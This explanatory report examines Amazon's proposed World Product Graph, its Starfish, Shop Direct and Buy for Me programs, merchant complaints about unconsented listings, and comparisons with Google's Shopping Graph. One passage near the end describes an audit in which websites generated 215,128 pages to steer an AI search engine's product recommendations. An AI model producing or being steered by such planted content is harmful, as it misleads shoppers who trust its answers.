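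The models were good at recognizing when two descriptions of an attribute meant the same thing, but much worse at deciding whether a difference mattered. The best model correctly applied the rules for telling variants apart in only 68% of cases. When asked directly whether two listings matched, most models too often merged different designs and too often separated listings of the same variant.

Sellers' titles may be part of the reason, since their wording apparently led the models to flag conflicts that didn't exist. When the researchers removed the titles, all ten models got better at applying the rules for base-level matches, by an average of 8.2 percentage points.

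### Facts about products and links between them

Vedula and colleagues plan to process new products daily or weekly and the full catalog once a month. That is frequent enough for details like a coffee machine's tank capacity but much too slow for prices and stock. Better language models would not solve this, because the difficulty is getting fresh data.

None of these 2026 studies reports how well software can identify "fits" links, which connect products that fit together. Vedula and colleagues' sample list of attributes for coffee makers includes the brewing method, pump pressure and tank capacity, but not the water filter that the machine takes.

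The closest thing to a test is a task in which You et al. asked models to distinguish a main product from its accessories and the other items in a bundle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99%, but recognizing that a cartridge is a printer accessory is much easier than knowing which printers it fits.

Dong's low opinion of inference dates from 2021, and models have improved greatly since then. An agent like DoorDash's could probably answer the shopper's question by finding Halden's page for the P640. Checking every possible combination in advance would be expensive, since 10,000 cartridges and 10,000 printers make 100 million pairs. Copying the links that manufacturers have already published would be far cheaper, which may be why the leaked document so strongly emphasizes how brands organize their own websites.

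## What has Amazon already built that points this way?

In 2025 Amazon was planning to copy product facts from brands' websites through a project called Starfish. The same year, it began showing shoppers goods from other companies' online stores through two programs, Shop Direct and Buy for Me. Much of what the World Product Graph would need is therefore already running in some form. Merchants have complained about the results.

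### Starfish

Business Insider reported on Starfish in July 2025, using leaked internal documents. Its goal was to make Amazon "the ultimate source of product information for all products worldwide." EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores* takes this phrase from Seller Labs, which sells software to Amazon's sellers.

Most of the reported work concerned listings already on Amazon. Outside sellers write many of these, and some leave fields blank or describe their goods badly. Starfish uses language models to fill in missing facts and rewrite titles and descriptions across millions of listings. It also makes new images and videos from existing material.

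If the seller of a water filter leaves out how much water it can treat, shoppers who narrow their search by capacity won't see it. If the software finds the capacity on the maker's website and adds it, the filter appears in the results and may sell. Amazon can increase its sales this way without stocking anything new.

The best-known figures from the leak are forecasts. Amazon planned to collect data from 200,000 brand websites in 2025, and it expected Starfish to add $7.5 billion that year to the total value of goods sold on its site. Amazon keeps only its fees on goods from outside sellers, so its own revenue would have risen by less. In December 2025 Seller Labs listed the 200,000 websites among the things Starfish was doing "right now," but that number matches Amazon's target for the year.

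No public figure shows whether Starfish reached either number. Seller Labs reports that Amazon tests the rewritten listings against the originals without telling sellers. In such a test, some shoppers see the original and others the rewritten version, and Amazon compares how much each group buys, so it can probably tell what the rewriting is worth.

### How Shop Direct and Buy for Me work

Shop Direct is much easier for shoppers to see than Starfish. PYMNTS's *Amazon Streamlines Direct Sales for Merchants* dates Shop Direct's launch to February 2025. When someone searches Amazon for a product it doesn't sell, the results may include another store's offer, labeled "Shop Direct." Tapping the offer's button shows a notice that the shopper is leaving Amazon, then opens the other store's website, where the shopper can buy the product.

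Buy for Me followed in April 2025 and covers some of the same goods. The shopper confirms the address, taxes, shipping fee and payment method on Amazon's checkout page. Amazon's shopping agent then places the order on the merchant's website with the shopper's details. The merchant ships the goods and handles any returns.

The merchant learns the customer's name and address, but Amazon creates a separate email address for each order and forwards messages in both directions. Amazon says this may also reduce duplicate promotional emails. Not having the customer's own email address hurts small brands that rely on their mailing lists to bring customers back.

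Shop Direct is meant for products that Amazon doesn't sell itself, so Amazon has to check whether a product listed on another store's page is already in its own catalog. The World Product Graph would also require this kind of product matching between Amazon's catalog and the rest of the web.

Marieke van Bruggen, who was among the first to publicize the merchants' complaints, believes Amazon's real purpose is to gather data for its merchandising and advertising. In assurances quoted by EcommerceBytes, Amazon tells merchants that it does not track what shoppers do on their sites after following a Shop Direct link. It says it does collect the details of each Buy for Me purchase, but forbids using them to decide what to stock, in what quantity or at what price. These assurances address merchandising but not advertising. They also don't cover what shoppers type and tap on Amazon's own pages,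 from which Amazon could learn a lot about which outside products its customers want.

### From 65,000 products to hundreds of millions

In November 2025 Amazon said that Buy for Me had grown from 65,000 products to more than 500,000, GeekWire reports. By March 2026 it covered tens of millions. Amazon said Shop Direct as a whole had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants.

In the same announcement, Amazon opened the program to feeds from Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce, companies that pass merchants' product data on to shopping sites. Since these feeds were just starting, Amazon must have collected the data on most of the 100 million products another way, presumably by crawling. The program already had twice as many merchants as there were websites in Starfish's plan for 2025, but Amazon has not said whether Starfish supplies any of Shop Direct's data.

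In the latest figures, from November 2026, Amazon says tens of millions of customers have discovered hundreds of millions of products from other stores since the launch. Schock (2026) reports the claim in *Amazon Shop Direct* but found no independent confirmation. The product figure seems to be a running total, so fewer products could be on offer at any one time.

Amazon has published no sales figures for either program. In March it said it had referred customers to other stores "millions of times," so most of the 100 million products cannot have brought their merchants a single visit. Modern Retail (2026) adds that Amazon can't tell whether a Shop Direct referral ends in a purchase, because customers buy on the merchant's site. This makes Shop Direct hard to judge as a business, but it matters less for a database, because a product that nobody clicks on can still help answer a shopper's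 question.

Merchants can now opt in through a website called the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace. They open an account, verify their site and send their catalog through a feed company or directly from their own software. They can see which of their products are visible to shoppers, and can leave at any time. Amazon charges nothing, but a feed company might. So far, only customers in the United States can use Shop Direct.

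Thompson (2026), in *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*, reports that Shop Direct's terms grant Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free license to use and reproduce merchants' catalog data and to create derivative works from it. Such a license would probably let Amazon put the data into the World Product Graph. However, Thompson's article is AI-generated, so merchants should check the terms themselves, including whether the license ends when they leave.

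Amazon is also learning more about what its existing sellers do elsewhere. In *Amazon will let sellers manage Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales*, Bishop (2026) describes a change announced in September that lets sellers run their business on those sites from an Amazon dashboard. Morton (2026) points out in *Amazon Opens Seller Central To eBay, Shopify, TikTok & Walmart* that this gives Amazon more data from outside its own site. For example, if a seller connects an eBay listing to an Amazon one, Amazon would know that the two describe the same product without relying on matching software.

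### Merchants who never signed up

Angie Chua, who runs the California stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, has avoided selling on Amazon since she founded the brand in 2016. In late December 2025 she noticed unusual orders from a "buyforme.amazon" email address, then found her catalog on Amazon. She complained in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) that Amazon had turned merchants like her into "drop shippers," businesses that send out goods another shop has sold.

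Several of the orders were for products that were out of stock or that she had removed from her store. Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers showed a pair of pants, which she has never sold. After Amazon told her it had taken the listings down, she still found incomplete ones with jumbled titles made from her keywords. She worries that these could draw searches away from her website.

Amanda Stewart found all 4,000 products from her children's clothing shop, Mochi Kids, on Amazon. She had received only about 16 orders through Buy for Me since November. One of her suppliers, an independent brand that forbids its retailers to sell its goods on Amazon, saw them there and contacted her, and she had to explain that she hadn't listed them.

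Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, told Bloomberg Law (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, 2026) that she didn't worry at first because "we were getting customers," but then people began to complain. The Financial Times heard from four business owners whose goods Amazon had listed without asking. Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent* reports that two of them had received orders for items that were out of stock or that Amazon had mispriced and mislabeled.

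The most worrying case for anyone concerned about crawling involves Sammy Gorin, a New York artist who sells to shops at wholesale prices through a password-protected part of her website. She had never joined Buy for Me, yet she could use it to buy a product from those pages. Shops that buy goods for resale can be exempt from sales tax, so she could face a tax bill if ordinary shoppers did the same. They would also see prices she hides to protect her profit margins and those of the shops she supplies.

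Amazon says it takes public product and price information from brands' websites. If so, Gorin's wholesale pages may have been less private than she thought. If not, Amazon's software took information that wasn't public.

In similar replies to several news outlets, Amazon called both programs tests that help customers find products and businesses reach new customers, and said it had received positive feedback. Businesses can opt out at any time by email, and Amazon says it removes them promptly. It also says it confirms that Buy for Me items are in stock, checks their prices and does not generate AI images of a brand's products. EcommerceBytes asked whether Chua's listings had been wrong, but Amazon did not answer that question in its statement.

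The right to opt out is of little use to merchants who don't know that Amazon has listed them. Several who spoke to Modern Retail found out only because Chua's video about the listings went viral. Opting out also appears to cover both programs, so a merchant who wants visits from Shop Direct but no orders from Buy for Me would have to accept both or neither. Emi Moon, a digital artist whose whole catalog appeared on Amazon, argues that Amazon should ask merchants before it lists them. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, was surprised that it didn't, because it normally makes brands apply, invites them or has them set up their own listings.

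It is hard to tell how common these problems are. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, which is few compared with the 400,000 merchants in Shop Direct. But only people who came across the survey could respond, and many merchants may not know they are in the program or may be happy with the extra sales. The number of merchants who have asked to leave would be a better measure, but Amazon has not published it.

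Feeds should prevent many of the mistakes, since a merchant's own system can report immediately that an item has sold out. But they don't address consent for merchants who never send one. Amazon's March announcement, two months after the complaints, still included instructions for opting out.

### Does the AWS shopping assistant bring in retailers' data?

In May 2026 AWS began offering other retailers the Agentic Shopping Assistant, a kit for building their own version of Alexa for Shopping. It includes starter code, technical designs and help from AWS staff. A retailer adds its own catalog and business rules, and Amazon says it can have an assistant running in about 60 days.

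The fashion brand Kate Spade was one of the first to use it. Its AI Gift Concierge, which launched in April, asks about the occasion and the recipient, then suggests products. It runs on Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and was tested for about two and a half months.

Retail Brew's *Amazon opens its AI shopping tech for business with retailers* says, without giving a source, that Amazon will get "first-party data" in return, meaning data that retailers collect from their own customers. But AWS told GeekWire that retailers keep control of their customer data, product catalogs and business rules.

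Neither article quotes the contract between AWS and the retailer, which would settle the matter. Part of the disagreement may be about what "get" means. A retailer that uses the kit stores and processes data on Amazon's computers, but that doesn't mean the staff who run Amazon's shop may look at it. AWS's version is more plausible, because AWS sells computing services to many of Amazon's competitors and would risk losing them if it passed their data to the shop. But a promise of "control" is vague, so retailers would want the contract to say that Amazon's shop can't use their data, even in summarized form.

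The announcement does describe some knowledge going the other way, from Alexa for Shopping to the Gift Concierge, which Amazon says draws on the questions customers asked Alexa and the answers that worked well.

Even if Retail Brew is right, the kit would add little to the World Product Graph. Kate Spade already publishes descriptions and prices of its handbags on its website, where a crawler could find them. The private data would mostly be about shoppers and what they ask for. That could be valuable to Amazon, but Amazon wouldn't need it to catalogue products.

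### Is the World Product Graph just Starfish?

No source establishes whether the World Product Graph is a new project, Starfish under a new name, or an extension of Starfish. The table compares what is known about the World Product Graph, Starfish and Shop Direct.

| | Starfish | Shop Direct | World Product Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Improve Amazon's listings | Show goods from other stores | Let shoppers research any product on Amazon |
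| Data from outside Amazon | Brands' websites | Merchants' websites and feeds | Brands' and retailers' websites and feeds |
| Links such as "fits" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Central to the proposal |
| Status | Under way in 2025 | Open to US shoppers | Proposed for October 2027 |

The strongest reason to suspect that the World Product Graph is Starfish under a new name is that their stated aims are almost identical. However, Amazon's researchers were already talking about a graph of all the world's products in 2017, so a shared aim doesn't prove that the two projects are the same. The dates also make a simple renaming less likely, because Amazon expected Starfish to raise sales in 2025, while the leaked PR/FAQ describes something that customers would first see in 2027.

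The World Product Graph also seems unlikely to be an entirely separate project, because Amazon would have little reason to build a second system for reading brands' websites when it could improve the one it has. Most likely, it would extend Starfish, and perhaps Shop Direct, by adding entries for goods that Amazon can't sell or refer shoppers to, as well as links between products.

One example is a discontinued coffee machine that still needs filters. If nobody sells the machine, Shop Direct has no offer to show, and if Amazon never stocked it, Starfish has no listing to improve.

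## How does the plan compare with Google's Shopping Graph?

Google already runs the closest thing to the database that Amazon is proposing. Its Shopping Graph has supplied product information to Google's services since 2021, and by May 2026 it held more than 60 billion listings. Amazon would start years behind in collecting other shops' prices and stock levels. Amazon's main advantage is that it knows what people buy and return, though mostly for goods sold on Amazon.

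### How the Shopping Graph works

If the office supplies chain wants Google to show its Halden 47XL cartridge, it can send a feed to Google Merchant Center, which collects product data from retailers. Halden can supply data too, since Google's *Working with merchants to give you more ways to shop* mentions information directly from both brands and retailers.

Google also crawls shops' websites. Many shops add markup to their product pages. These labels in the page's code, which shoppers don't see, identify details such as the price and part number, so software can extract them with much less guesswork. According to the vendor Anglera, the Shopping Graph's data comes mainly from feeds, supplemented by crawled pages and their markup.

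Google then has to match each listing to a product. Anglera says the GTIN, the number under a product's barcode, is the most reliable way to do this. If the manufacturer never assigned one, the merchant can give the brand and part number instead. If the chain's feed includes the right number, Google should attach the listing to the right cartridge even with the cryptic title "HLDN 47 XL blk ink 1pk."

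Sellers' listings don't always include what a shopper wants to know, so Google also draws on reviews, articles and YouTube videos. For someone looking for a lightweight puffer coat for extreme weather, Google says its software searches these sources for evidence of how each coat performs in the cold.

In August 2026 Rijo, in *Home decor inspo searches gain 300% in a month, Google finds*, counted five Google services that use data from the Shopping Graph. One of the most important for Amazon's plan is AI Mode, which answers searches with written text, like a chatbot. Josh Uebergang, an e-commerce marketer, argues in AdNews' *Google's AI shopping results will reshape retail search budgets* (2026) that product data now matters more than advertising budgets. If a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket under $300 that can reach Hobart this week, Google assembles the answer from facts such as price,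 stock and shipping speed. A shop that leaves out its shipping times could miss the sale however much it spends on ads.

Advertising still matters to some extent, though. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, found four paid placements in a single AI Mode answer.

Being in the database also doesn't guarantee that shoppers will see a product. In July 2026, a study by Productrise found that AI Mode showed 95% fewer products than standard search, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents*.

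### What does Google count as a listing?

The Shopping Graph grew from 45 billion listings in October 2024 (Scott, 2024, *Google Shopping's getting a big transformation*) to more than 50 billion by November 2025. The latest official figure, published in May 2026, is over 60 billion (Google, 2026, *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*).

Google's latest official refresh rate dates from April 2026, when it reported updating 2 billion listings every hour out of a total of 50 billion (Google, 2026). In its May announcement, Google raised the total but gave no refresh rate. In September Heiko Hotz, who works on AI strategy at Google, wrote on his own LinkedIn account that the company updates "billions" of listings an hour, but he cited no source.

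Google's two billion updates an hour amount to more than 550,000 a second, so most of them probably arrive in feeds rather than through a crawler loading one page at a time. At that rate, Google could update all 60 billion listings in 30 hours if it took them in turn. It presumably updates some far more often than others, since the price of a popular phone changes more often than that of a spare shelf bracket. A shopper therefore can't tell from the 30-hour figure how old a particular price is.

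The total also doesn't show how many products Google covers. Google's own example of a listing is one shade of a Clinique foundation at one Sephora store in New York. If a foundation comes in 30 shades and 400 stores stock them all, that makes 12,000 listings for 30 products, or for one product if the shades don't count separately. The Shopping Graph would cover a billion products if each had 60 listings on average, or ten billion if each had six. Google hasn't published the average, and its April announcement confusingly called the 50 billion listings "products."

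For the same reason, the growth from 50 to 60 billion may reflect more stores reporting their stock rather than more kinds of goods. The 60 billion is also not comparable with the hundreds of millions of products that Amazon claims for Shop Direct, because Google is counting offers.

Some products may be missing from Google's total. Anglera points out that shopping feeds require a price, so distributors that show prices only to approved customers can participate only partially. A discontinued coffee machine may also have no current listing, though its owner can still find the manufacturer's old support page or a forum post about filters through Google's ordinary web search. The World Product Graph would therefore have to compete with Google's whole search engine as well as the Shopping Graph.

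### How Google opens checkout to other shops

Google also lets shoppers buy from other retailers without leaving its services. In January 2026, it introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), shared rules for how AI agents and shops exchange information. Google developed it with a group of retail companies, and anyone can use it.

The rules prevent a lot of duplicated work. If five AI companies each needed a custom connection to 1,000 shops, programmers would need to build 5,000 connections. With shared rules, each company and each shop adapts its own system once, for a total of 1,005 adaptations.

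Suppose the owner of a Halden P610 asks Gemini for black ink. Gemini finds the 47XL in the Shopping Graph and uses UCP to add one to a cart in the office chain's system. The owner can then pay with Google Pay or finish the order on the chain's website. Either way, the chain remains the "merchant of record," the business that legally makes the sale. UCP also covers what happens after the purchase.

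In May Google added the Universal Cart, which holds goods from several shops. It tracks price drops, reports when something is back in stock, and works across Google's services. PPC Land (2026) describes it as a new interface on top of the Shopping Graph rather than a new database. Nike, Target, Walmart and some Shopify merchants were among the first shops due to offer checkout from the cart. Google planned to start in the United States that summer, and to extend UCP checkout to Canada and Australia and later to Britain.

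The cart can check whether products fit together, which is close to what Amazon's staff want. If someone building a computer adds parts from several retailers, the cart warns them when two parts are incompatible and suggests alternatives. Google presented this feature a year and a half before the proposed launch of the World Product Graph. Google attributes the warnings to its Gemini models' reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the Shopping Graph stores which parts fit together or Gemini infers it each time. Google's announcement gives no figures for how often the warnings are right.

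Google has a separate set of rules, the Agent Payments Protocol, for purchases that an agent makes by itself. The shopper specifies the brands, the products and a spending limit, and the agent buys only if an offer meets those conditions. The system keeps a tamper-proof record of what the shopper authorized. If the agent orders the wrong item, the shopper and the retailer can both consult that record when arranging a return.

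Amazon was not among the retail partners Google named in January, but in April it joined UCP's Tech Council, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the payments company Stripe. The council reviews proposed changes and sets the technical direction, according to a press release from the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) described the move as a sign that Amazon might be changing its approach to AI.

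The evidence for a change of course is weak. A seat on the council gives Amazon influence over the rules but doesn't oblige it to let anyone use them to shop on Amazon. A month later, Google's list of shops for the Universal Cart did not include Amazon, and Amazon has since blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Amazon may be more interested in UCP as a buyer, since Buy for Me would probably make fewer mistakes if it could get price and stock data directly from each shop's system.

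### Amazon's own goods on Google

Until July 2025, Amazon was one of the biggest advertisers on Google Shopping, where retailers pay to show products with a picture and a price. Its American "impression share", measured against the median competing retailer, fell from 60% on July 21 to zero two days later. A 60% share means roughly that when a typical rival's ad was competing for a place, Amazon's ad appeared 60% of the time.

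Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Left US Google Shopping A Year Ago & Never Came Back* (2026) reports that Amazon's ads disappeared in Britain, Germany and other countries on the same day, but were back within a month in every foreign market that the advertising company Smarter Ecommerce tracked. In the United States, the marketing agency Tinuiti still put Amazon's share at 0% in the second quarter of 2026.

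Amazon withdrew only part of its advertising from Google. It kept buying text ads in Google's American search results and advertising products on Microsoft's shopping service. Neither Amazon nor Google has explained the decision.

Tinuiti's research director, Mark Ballard, suggested that Amazon switched off its Google ads to test whether they brought in sales it would not have made anyway. Amazon had cut its American ads sharply for a few weeks in May and June 2025, then restored them, which looks like a trial run. A year is a long time for a test, so if there was one, Amazon has probably seen the result and decided that the American ads weren't worth the money. A dispute with Google or a change in budgets could also explain why the ads stopped.

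Amazon's free listings had also disappeared from Google's American search results by August 18, 2025. Before July 25, they appeared in 428,984 of the unpaid product cards there, Search Engine Journal reported. It is unclear who removed them or whether they have returned.

Spending on Google Shopping grew even without Amazon's ads. Tinuiti found that it rose 14% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2025 and 16% in the fourth. Walmart and the Chinese retailers Temu and Shein took over some of Amazon's ad space. Google might have earned more if Amazon had kept bidding, but its shopping results evidently don't depend on one retailer.

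The effect on shoppers is limited. If Amazon's offer for the 47XL is missing from Google's product results, shoppers can still find the cartridge there from the office chain, but they have one fewer price to compare, and perhaps not the cheapest. Only goods that nobody else sells would disappear from those results completely. Amazon's pages may still appear among the ordinary search results.

### The two databases compared

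An asterisk marks each Amazon entry that rests only on the leaked document.

| | Google's Shopping Graph | Amazon's World Product Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since 2021 | Proposed, with a release date of October 1, 2027* |
| Coverage | Over 60 billion listings; number of products unpublished | Virtually every product sold, according to the document and unnamed people |
| Sources of data | Feeds from retailers and brands, crawled pages, reviews, videos | Feeds from some brands and retailers*; crawling of other retailers' sites* |
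| Freshness | About 2 billion listings updated an hour, as of April 2026 | Continuous updates from contributors*; no figure for crawled pages |
| Purchase and return records | Some orders through Google's checkout; the merchant makes the sale | No reported plan; Amazon has records for its own store |
| Who may use it | Shoppers, through Google's services; Google also promotes it to retailers building AI assistants | Shoppers on Amazon*; no reported plan for outside access |
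| How it earns money | Ads beside search results and in AI answers | Not reported; most likely through more sales and ads on Amazon |
| Why a merchant would take part | Visitors and orders for its own shop | Not reported; a brand sold on Amazon might sell more there |

Google's lead is greatest in data on prices and stock. An office-supply chain, for example, has a reason to keep its Google feed up to date, because Google sends it customers without competing for the sale. Amazon sells office supplies itself, so it can't count on getting the same feed. If the chain refused, Amazon could crawl its website, but it would then depend on web pages while Google received corrections directly from the chain.

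Hotz made a similar argument in his LinkedIn post, contrasting the Shopping Graph's coverage of the open web with "closed marketplaces." He used to work for Amazon and now advises companies on AI, and he seems to be writing for retailers choosing a supplier for their own shopping assistants. He didn't mention the gaps in Google's data, but Rijo's article on the post reports that independent studies have found large differences between what Google's catalog contains and what shoppers see or pay.

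Merchants' enthusiasm could also fade if AI Mode shows far fewer products than standard search, because more shops would be sending Google data and getting few visitors in return. Google itself earns less per search from AI Mode. Webster (2026), in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, argues that Google's plan to make up the difference depends on a business model it has never made work. Google could fit more ads into each answer, as it has begun to do, but shoppers may then trust the answers less.

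Amazon can learn things from its sales records that no feed contains. If customers who bought a Halden P640 keep returning the 47XL cartridge, it probably doesn't fit, whatever the sellers claim, and if they reorder the 52XL every few months, that one probably fits. Google sees some of the orders placed through its checkout, but it misses most activity on shops' own websites, and returns go to the merchant. Merchants could report returns to Google, but the office chain might not want to reveal how many of its cartridges customers return.

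This advantage is weakest for products Amazon doesn't sell, where the World Product Graph would need it most. Amazon has never sold the household's coffee machine, so it has no record of who owns one or which filters those people kept. A customer might have mentioned in a review that a filter fitted that model. Otherwise Amazon would depend on the manufacturer's website, which Google can also read. Fast delivery is a good reason to order from Amazon once the shopper knows which filter to buy, but it doesn't help identify the right one.

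However, Amazon doesn't need 60 billion listings to answer the household's question. One accurate entry each for the filter and the machine would be enough, because whether they fit doesn't depend on how many stores stock the filter. Building a database of product facts would take much less work than copying the Shopping Graph, and manufacturers have less reason than rival retailers to withhold those facts. But the database wouldn't show whether the hardware chain sells the filter for less.

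## Would more product data make Amazon's shopping assistant more accurate?

More data would probably help Alexa for Shopping with questions that Amazon's own pages can't answer, such as whether a filter fits a machine Amazon has never sold. It would do little about mistakes the assistant makes when it already has the right facts. Amazon has not published how many of the assistant's errors are of each kind, so nobody outside the company can say how much accuracy would improve. According to the leaked document, better data might also save money by letting the assistant run on cheaper AI models.

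### The complaint and the 97%

According to ПРАЙМ, Amazon's staff wrote that many of the assistant's answers were factually wrong or incomplete, and that customers lacked the expertise to notice. That lack of expertise makes the errors more serious. Someone who asks whether a cartridge fits their printer doesn't know the answer, so they will discover a mistaken "yes" only when the cartridge won't go in, and may never discover a mistaken "no".

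Amazon replied that the document's data on quality was badly out of date and that the assistant is about 97% accurate. The staff and the company could both be right, because the staff wrote "many" without giving a percentage, and Amazon says the assistant has helped customers "billions of times." At a 3% error rate, even one billion answers would include 30 million wrong ones. Amazon also says it has made more than 50 technical upgrades to the assistant since its early days.

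Accounts of the document use the name "Rufus", which may be a clue to its age. Amazon dropped that name in the United States in May 2026 but kept it in Japan until November 12, according to AiSeek's *Amazon renames shopping AI in Japan* (2026). The clue is weak, though, because people often keep using a product's old name.

In its reported reply, Amazon does not explain which questions the 97% figure covers, whether people or software marked the answers, whether an incomplete answer counts as correct, or what the answers were checked against. The marketplace seller in the earlier example claims that the Halden 47XL cartridge fits every P600 printer, which is false for the P640. If the answers were checked against Amazon's own listings, an assistant that repeated this claim to a P640 owner would get full marks. Such a test would measure how well the assistant reads its sources, but the World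 Product Graph is supposed to improve the sources.

The assistant's average accuracy can also hide a weak spot. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy, such as whether a jacket is machine washable, and the assistant gets 99.5% of them right. If the rest are about which products fit together and it gets only 75% of those right, its overall accuracy is still about 97%.

Shoppers often ask several questions in a row, which raises their chance of getting a wrong answer. If 3% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, about 14% of five-question sessions would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵). Real errors probably cluster, because one bad product record can spoil every answer about that product. Clustering could lower the share of sessions with an error to as little as 3%, if all five answers in each affected session were wrong. The share can't exceed 15%, which would require that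 no session had more than one error, so 14% is close to the worst case.

Amazon's sales figures can't show whether more product data would make the assistant more accurate. Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim that customers who use the assistant are 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who don't, but a customer wrongly told that a product fits may also buy it. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* quotes the company calling customer feedback "the best way to improve the experience," but customers can't report mistakes they don't notice. Returns would be more informative. If customers who were told that a cartridge fits keep returning it, Amazon can tell that something is wrong without relying on anyone's expertise.

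### How the assistant produces an answer

Alexa for Shopping combines Rufus, which Amazon released as a test version in February 2024, with Alexa+, the newer AI version of its voice assistant. Amazon has described the main parts of the system, though not exactly how they work together.

Suppose the owner of a P640 opens the page for the 47XL and asks whether it fits. Software called a router chooses a language model to handle the question. It can pick from several on Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies rent AI models. Other software retrieves relevant material. Amazon says answers to questions on a product page draw on the listing's details, customer reviews and other customers' questions and answers. The assistant can also use information from the web, and Amazon has been expanding a knowledge graph of product attributes and customer preferences for the assistant. The language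 model then writes a reply from the retrieved material.

Engineers call this "retrieval-augmented generation." Its main advantage is that it avoids the slow, expensive training needed for the model to memorize the catalog. If Halden adds a printer to its list this morning, the assistant can use the new list as soon as the listing changes.

Some questions hardly need a language model. In Japan, shoppers can ask whether a product's price is higher or lower than it has been over the past 90 days. Amazon keeps records of its own prices, so software can look up the answer, and the model only has to put it into a sentence. The World Product Graph could make questions about fit almost as simple to answer by storing links such as the one between the P640 and the 52XL.

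### Which mistakes could a fuller database fix?

The assistant could give the P640 owner a wrong answer for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Would a fuller database help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Amazon has no record of which cartridge the P640 takes | Yes, if Halden publishes it and Amazon can obtain it |
| Wrong data | The assistant relies on the seller who claims that the 47XL fits all P600 printers | Partly, because Halden's list could overrule the seller |
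| Failed retrieval | Amazon has the P640's record, but the software finds the P610's instead | Probably not, and more similar records could make it worse |
| Faulty reasoning | The model sees the right record but still recommends the 47XL | Only if a stored link makes the reasoning unnecessary |

More data is most likely to help where facts are missing. In their 2020 study, Dong and colleagues had to look beyond Amazon's product pages for a quarter of the correct values in their sample. An assistant that reads only those pages can't answer questions about such values, however good its language model is.

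An assistant that lacks the data can avoid a wrong answer by saying it doesn't have the information. Missing data causes an error only when the model guesses, so Amazon could raise accuracy by making the assistant more cautious, without crawling any websites. The P640 owner would then get an honest answer but would still have to visit Halden's site, which is what Amazon's staff want to prevent.

Some missing facts aren't published anywhere. In a post on Amazon's seller forum, *Rufus Giving False Information / Raising "Features" Not Part of Product Details*, a seller complains that the assistant raised the question of whether a refrigerator magnet leaves residue. The seller has never seen a magnet that does, but Amazon's product form has no field for saying so. Another maker's website might mention residue, but many makers probably never thought it worth mentioning. A new field on Amazon's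 form might fill gaps like this better than crawling other websites would.

The database may also lack facts about how products perform in use. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Amazon's World Product Graph*, gives choosing a vacuum cleaner as an example of where the database might help, and suggests it could let shoppers compare models and check compatibility. Manufacturers can supply a vacuum's weight and the bags it takes, but they are less reliable on whether it is annoyingly loud or breaks after a year. Amazon's staff say customers look for answers on review sites and tech forums, among other places, but the database would reportedly draw on brands and retailers. Although Amazon has its own reviews of the vacuums it sells, the assistant might have little more than the manufacturer's description for the others.

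Crawling also brings in errors. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes two audits of Perplexity, whose AI answers questions by searching the web. Trellner Research found that three linked websites had tried to influence AI search services by generating 215,128 pages about the "best software", and had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations for claims about technology companies and found that 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited.

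The AI Downside is a blog about AI's failings, so it has a reason to choose examples that make AI look bad. The second audit also concerned companies rather than products. But the first shows how quickly people will produce pages for AI to read when a recommendation is worth money. Amazon would be less exposed to such pages if it mostly crawled the sites of manufacturers and established retailers. The risk would grow as it added smaller shops to cover "virtually every" product.

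Retrieval could get harder as the database grows, because a database with every Halden printer ever made would have more records that look like the P640's. Searching for exact model numbers would help, but shoppers don't always type them correctly.

The coffee seller quoted by ConsumerAffairs had a different problem. The assistant had put a check mark beside "bitterness," as if it were a good point. The seller said the coffee had a 4.4 rating and that hardly anyone had complained about bitterness. More facts about coffee would not have prevented this, because the software had either misread the reviews or failed to recognize that most buyers dislike bitterness. The complaint is old and sellers want favorable descriptions, so this example doesn't show how common such mistakes are now.

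Recent models still make reasoning errors even when given the right facts, as the Alibaba test showed, although its questions were deliberately difficult.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the assistant gets 300 of 10,000 questions wrong, half of them because of missing data, and the database supplies the missing fact in two-thirds of those cases. That would remove 100 errors and raise accuracy from 97% to 98%, provided the new data doesn't cause new mistakes.

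The assistant's published accuracy might fall even if the database works, because people will start asking about products that Amazon doesn't sell, for which it has less data. Suppose these questions make up a fifth of the total and the assistant gets 90% of them right. If it gets 98% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 96.4%, lower than before. Shoppers would still be better off, because they would get better answers to the old questions and usually correct answers to the new ones. To judge the database fairly, Amazon would have to compare accuracy on the same questions before and after introducing it.

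### What have outsiders found?

GeekWire tried the assistant in 2024 on the kind of question the World Product Graph is supposed to answer. A reporter wanted a trainer, a stand that turns a road bike into a stationary one. He owned a Raleigh Cadent 2 but didn't know its wheel size. The assistant told him to look for a trainer that takes 700c wheels and quick-release axles, and suggested several. He found the advice helpful and accurate.

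To answer, the assistant needed facts about a bike he already owned as well as the trainers for sale. So it could sometimes connect two products long before the proposed database. But this was only one question, and an assistant that got half of such questions right would still have a 50% chance of getting it right. Even 20 questions wouldn't be enough to check Amazon's figure, because an assistant with 97% accuracy would have a 54% chance of making no mistakes.

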